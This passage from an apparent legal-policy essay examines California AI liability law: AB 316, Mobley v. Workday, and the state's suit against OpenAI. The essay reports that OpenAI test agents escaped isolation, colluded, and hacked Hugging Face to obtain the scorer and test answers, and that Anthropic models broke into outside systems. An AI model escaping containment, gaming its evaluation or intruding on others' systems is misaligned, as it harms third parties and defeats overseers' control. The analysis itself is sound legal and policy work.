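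The preserved right to argue foreseeability is in tension with what some legislators wanted. The Assembly's judiciary committee had expected defendants to argue that an autonomous system "acted unforeseeably", and described this as an argument the bill was meant to block. Under the enacted text, the manager may still argue that nobody could have known the agent would do it, though not that the agent did it by itself, and a jury will hear much the same facts either way.

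The difference is still real, because the permitted argument can fail on the evidence. The tenant might produce the developer's warning that the agent sometimes switches equipment off, or reports of frozen pipes in other buildings. Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact events, and burst pipes are a foreseeable result of giving software unrestricted control of a boiler in January. As agents become better known for doing unexpected things, the argument should weaken, at least for defendants who set no limits.

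Comparative fault, by contrast, divides responsibility among several parties. A jury might find the manager 40% at fault, the agent's developer 50%, and the tenant 10% for storing goods on the floor. The tenant would recover $54,000 of the $60,000. The jury could not assign a share to the agent, because the statute refers to the fault of "any other person or entity" and the agent is neither.

AB 316 also leaves plaintiffs to prove any state of mind their claim requires. The Assembly committee asked how lawsuits for fraud, defamation or discrimination would work when AI is the source of the harm and the plaintiff must show intent. If a company's agent invents an accusation against a rival shop, the company can argue that none of its people knew of the statement or meant to harm anyone. The statute allows this argument because the company is disputing part of the plaintiff's case, not blaming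 the software.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on a software vendor's responsibility for automated rejections does not depend on AB 316. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening software, and all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. Mobley sued Workday, not the employers, in federal court in California.

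Federal discrimination law mainly regulates employers, but its definition of an employer includes the employer's agents. "Agent" here has its older legal meaning, a person or company that acts for another, so the agent in question was Workday, not its program. Workday replied that it only supplied tools, which its customers configured and used.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the agency theory proceed. On the facts Mobley alleged, employers had delegated to Workday the traditional hiring task of deciding which applicants to reject and which to move forward. Workday's role was no less significant because software performed it instead of a person. Lin wrote that an artificial distinction between software and human decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". Otherwise, an employer could avoid responsibility for a biased screener by buying one from a company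 beyond the law's reach.

The theory has a limit that resembles the difference between assistive and replacement definitions. Lin contrasted software that takes part in the decision with a tool that mechanically applies the employer's criteria, as a spreadsheet does. The seller of a spreadsheet is not its customers' agent. A vendor therefore becomes more exposed to liability as its product takes over more of the work. Perplexity, however, was not the one accessing Amazon, even though it chose every click. The two results are compatible because the hacking statute concerns who entered a computer, while discrimination law concerns who performed an employer's function.

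Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because Mobley had not plausibly alleged that Workday meant to discriminate. The surviving claims were for disparate impact, which a plaintiff can prove by showing that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, whatever anyone intended, so the case could continue even though the "decision-maker" was a program with no intentions to examine.

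In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified the age discrimination claim as a nationwide collective action, which lets other rejected applicants aged 40 or over join. Workday had told the court that employers used its software to reject about 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. The ruling did not settle whether the software discriminates, which Mobley still had to prove, or whether Workday was in fact the employers' agent.

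### The break-in at Hugging Face

A job applicant in Mobley's position at least knows what the employer used the software for. In July 2026, however, agents built on OpenAI's experimental models acted outside any task their developer had set. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

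METR (2026), an independent research group that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had been communicating. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes METR's finding that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that graded the agents' work. Hugging Face's own investigation described the intrusion as an attempt to obtain the test answers. On either account, the agents were trying to do better on a test that people had set, by means nobody had approved.

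Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or hosted applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

After the OpenAI incident, Anthropic checked its own records and found that its models had also broken into outside systems during tests. Techdirt reports that Anthropic had told the models in some prompts that they were in a simulation, which was untrue because of a configuration error. Responsibility is easier to assign when an agent follows a false assurance from its developer than when it gets through a barrier, because the human mistake is plain.

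### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The state's two claims, unlike claims under federal hacking law, don't require proof of intentional access.

One claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested models under strict control and constant oversight. The other claim is for public nuisance, an interference with rights that a whole community shares. The state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers any computer connected to the internet, and wants a court to order the company to remove the danger.

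It also asks for restitution, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. According to the state, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of this size. The total could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements or the customers who relied on them. The order to change how OpenAI tests its models is probably the more important remedy.

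In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state rejects talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It bases this on several allegations:

- OpenAI knew that its models could find new weaknesses in computer systems, and that they sometimes took destructive or deceptive steps to complete a task.
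- It deliberately left out or removed protections while testing them.
- In the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources.
- It learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack, days later.

The strongest of these allegations is the one about warning signs. If OpenAI's staff had evidence in June that agents were reaching the internet, an attack in July was foreseeable without any theory of how AI behaves. The other allegations are weaker. Testing how dangerous a model can be may require removing the training that makes it refuse, so doing that is not careless in itself if the barriers around the test are sound. Learning of the attack from the victim shows poor monitoring, but not that OpenAI should have expected an attack.

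OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and the state also uses those warnings against it. The law on foreseeability gives a developer less reason to stay ignorant than the law on spoofing or the *Quoine* test for mistaken contracts, though using the warnings this way may seem to punish candour. In negligence, a court asks what a reasonable developer would have foreseen, and a developer that ran no checks can lose for that reason. However, neither of California's claims is for negligence. The claim over misleading statements depends on whether they were likely to deceive people. In nuisance cases, California courts have looked at what a defendant knew about the hazard it helped to create, which makes the alleged warning signs even more important.

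OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published and to stronger safeguards, and did not blame the agents. His point about other labs could help show that OpenAI's precautions were normal for the industry, but it also supports the state, because OpenAI could foresee a problem that every lab had identified.

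The misleading-statements claim looks safer for the state than the nuisance claim. It depends on whether what people at OpenAI wrote about their testing was accurate, so the agents' autonomy hardly matters. Against the nuisance claim, OpenAI can argue that the break-in is over, that it affected one company, and that nuisance law exists for continuing hazards such as polluted water. The state can respond with its allegation of similar attacks on other databases, some of them belonging to foreign governments, but it will have to show a continuing danger, not just a series of past failures.

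### Whether AB 316 applies

*California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes Bonta as saying at a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." That is the principle behind AB 316, but the first page of the complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which allows public bodies to abate a nuisance.

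AB 316 gives nobody a right to sue. It would become relevant if OpenAI defended itself in court by arguing that its agents had acted on their own, which the company has shown no sign of wanting to do.

If OpenAI tried that defence, the parties would dispute the statute's wording. AB 316 applies where AI has allegedly caused "a harm to the plaintiff", but the plaintiff here is the People of the State of California, and the agents attacked Hugging Face. The state could reply that a public nuisance is by definition a harm to the public, in whose name it is suing. That reply works for the nuisance claim but less well for the Unfair Competition Law claim, which the attorney general can bring without showing that the state suffered any harm. This difficulty would not arise if Hugging Face itself sued OpenAI.

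### Do definitions matter once people are liable?

The Assembly committee that analysed AB 316 cited a 1996 essay in which Judge Frank Easterbrook argued that a "law of cyberspace" made no more sense than a "law of the horse", and that general principles could handle most new problems. On this view, the long argument over how to define AI is mostly a distraction, because courts can decide whether whoever built the agent or whoever put it to use should pay.

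California's suit is good evidence for that view. Neither of the laws behind its claims defines AI, and the state does not have to show whether the agents at Hugging Face were pursuing human-defined objectives. The same is true of the Truckee tenant. Baker McKenzie expects ordinary doctrines on defective products, component parts and failures to warn to play a large part in California lawsuits over agents, and those doctrines apply to boilers as well as software.

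But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and only if the victim finds out. The shopkeeper whose shop was flooded knows at once, while someone whose job application an agent ranked 129th out of 140 may never learn that software was involved. The duty to notify applicants therefore has to exist beforehand, and whether it does depends on the scope of a statute. The Senate committee quoted a similar warning about the most powerful models from Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who wrote that waiting for concrete harms would "almost certainly result in regulation being too late".

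California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Loss of control over a model counts as one if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, and the state said it did not meet the threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A company could therefore lose control of hundreds of agents and have no duty under that provision to report it, as long as nobody was killed or injured.

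The gap in SB 53 was in its scope trigger, not its definition of AI, which uses nearly the same autonomy-neutral wording as AB 316. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, regrets that Governor Newsom vetoed his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to report when a model acted autonomously, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. The attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified, because the bill reserved "critical harm" for disasters such as mass casualties. But developers would have had to consider the risk of harm as well as actual injuries.

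Scope also affects liability. The Unfair Competition Law treats a violation of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice, and California courts may presume that someone who broke a safety statute was negligent. If SB 53 had clearly required a report, the state could have cited the failure to file one. Where no statute sets a duty in advance, the plaintiff has to convince a court of what a careful developer would have done, with few cases to rely on and the developer holding much of the evidence. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

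The argument from liability is right about who should pay, and it is a good reason not to spend years perfecting a definition of "agent" for tort law. But it does not work for rules on testing, notice or reporting, which bind a company only if they cover its software before anything goes wrong. OpenAI seems to accept part of this. In August, before the state sued, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).
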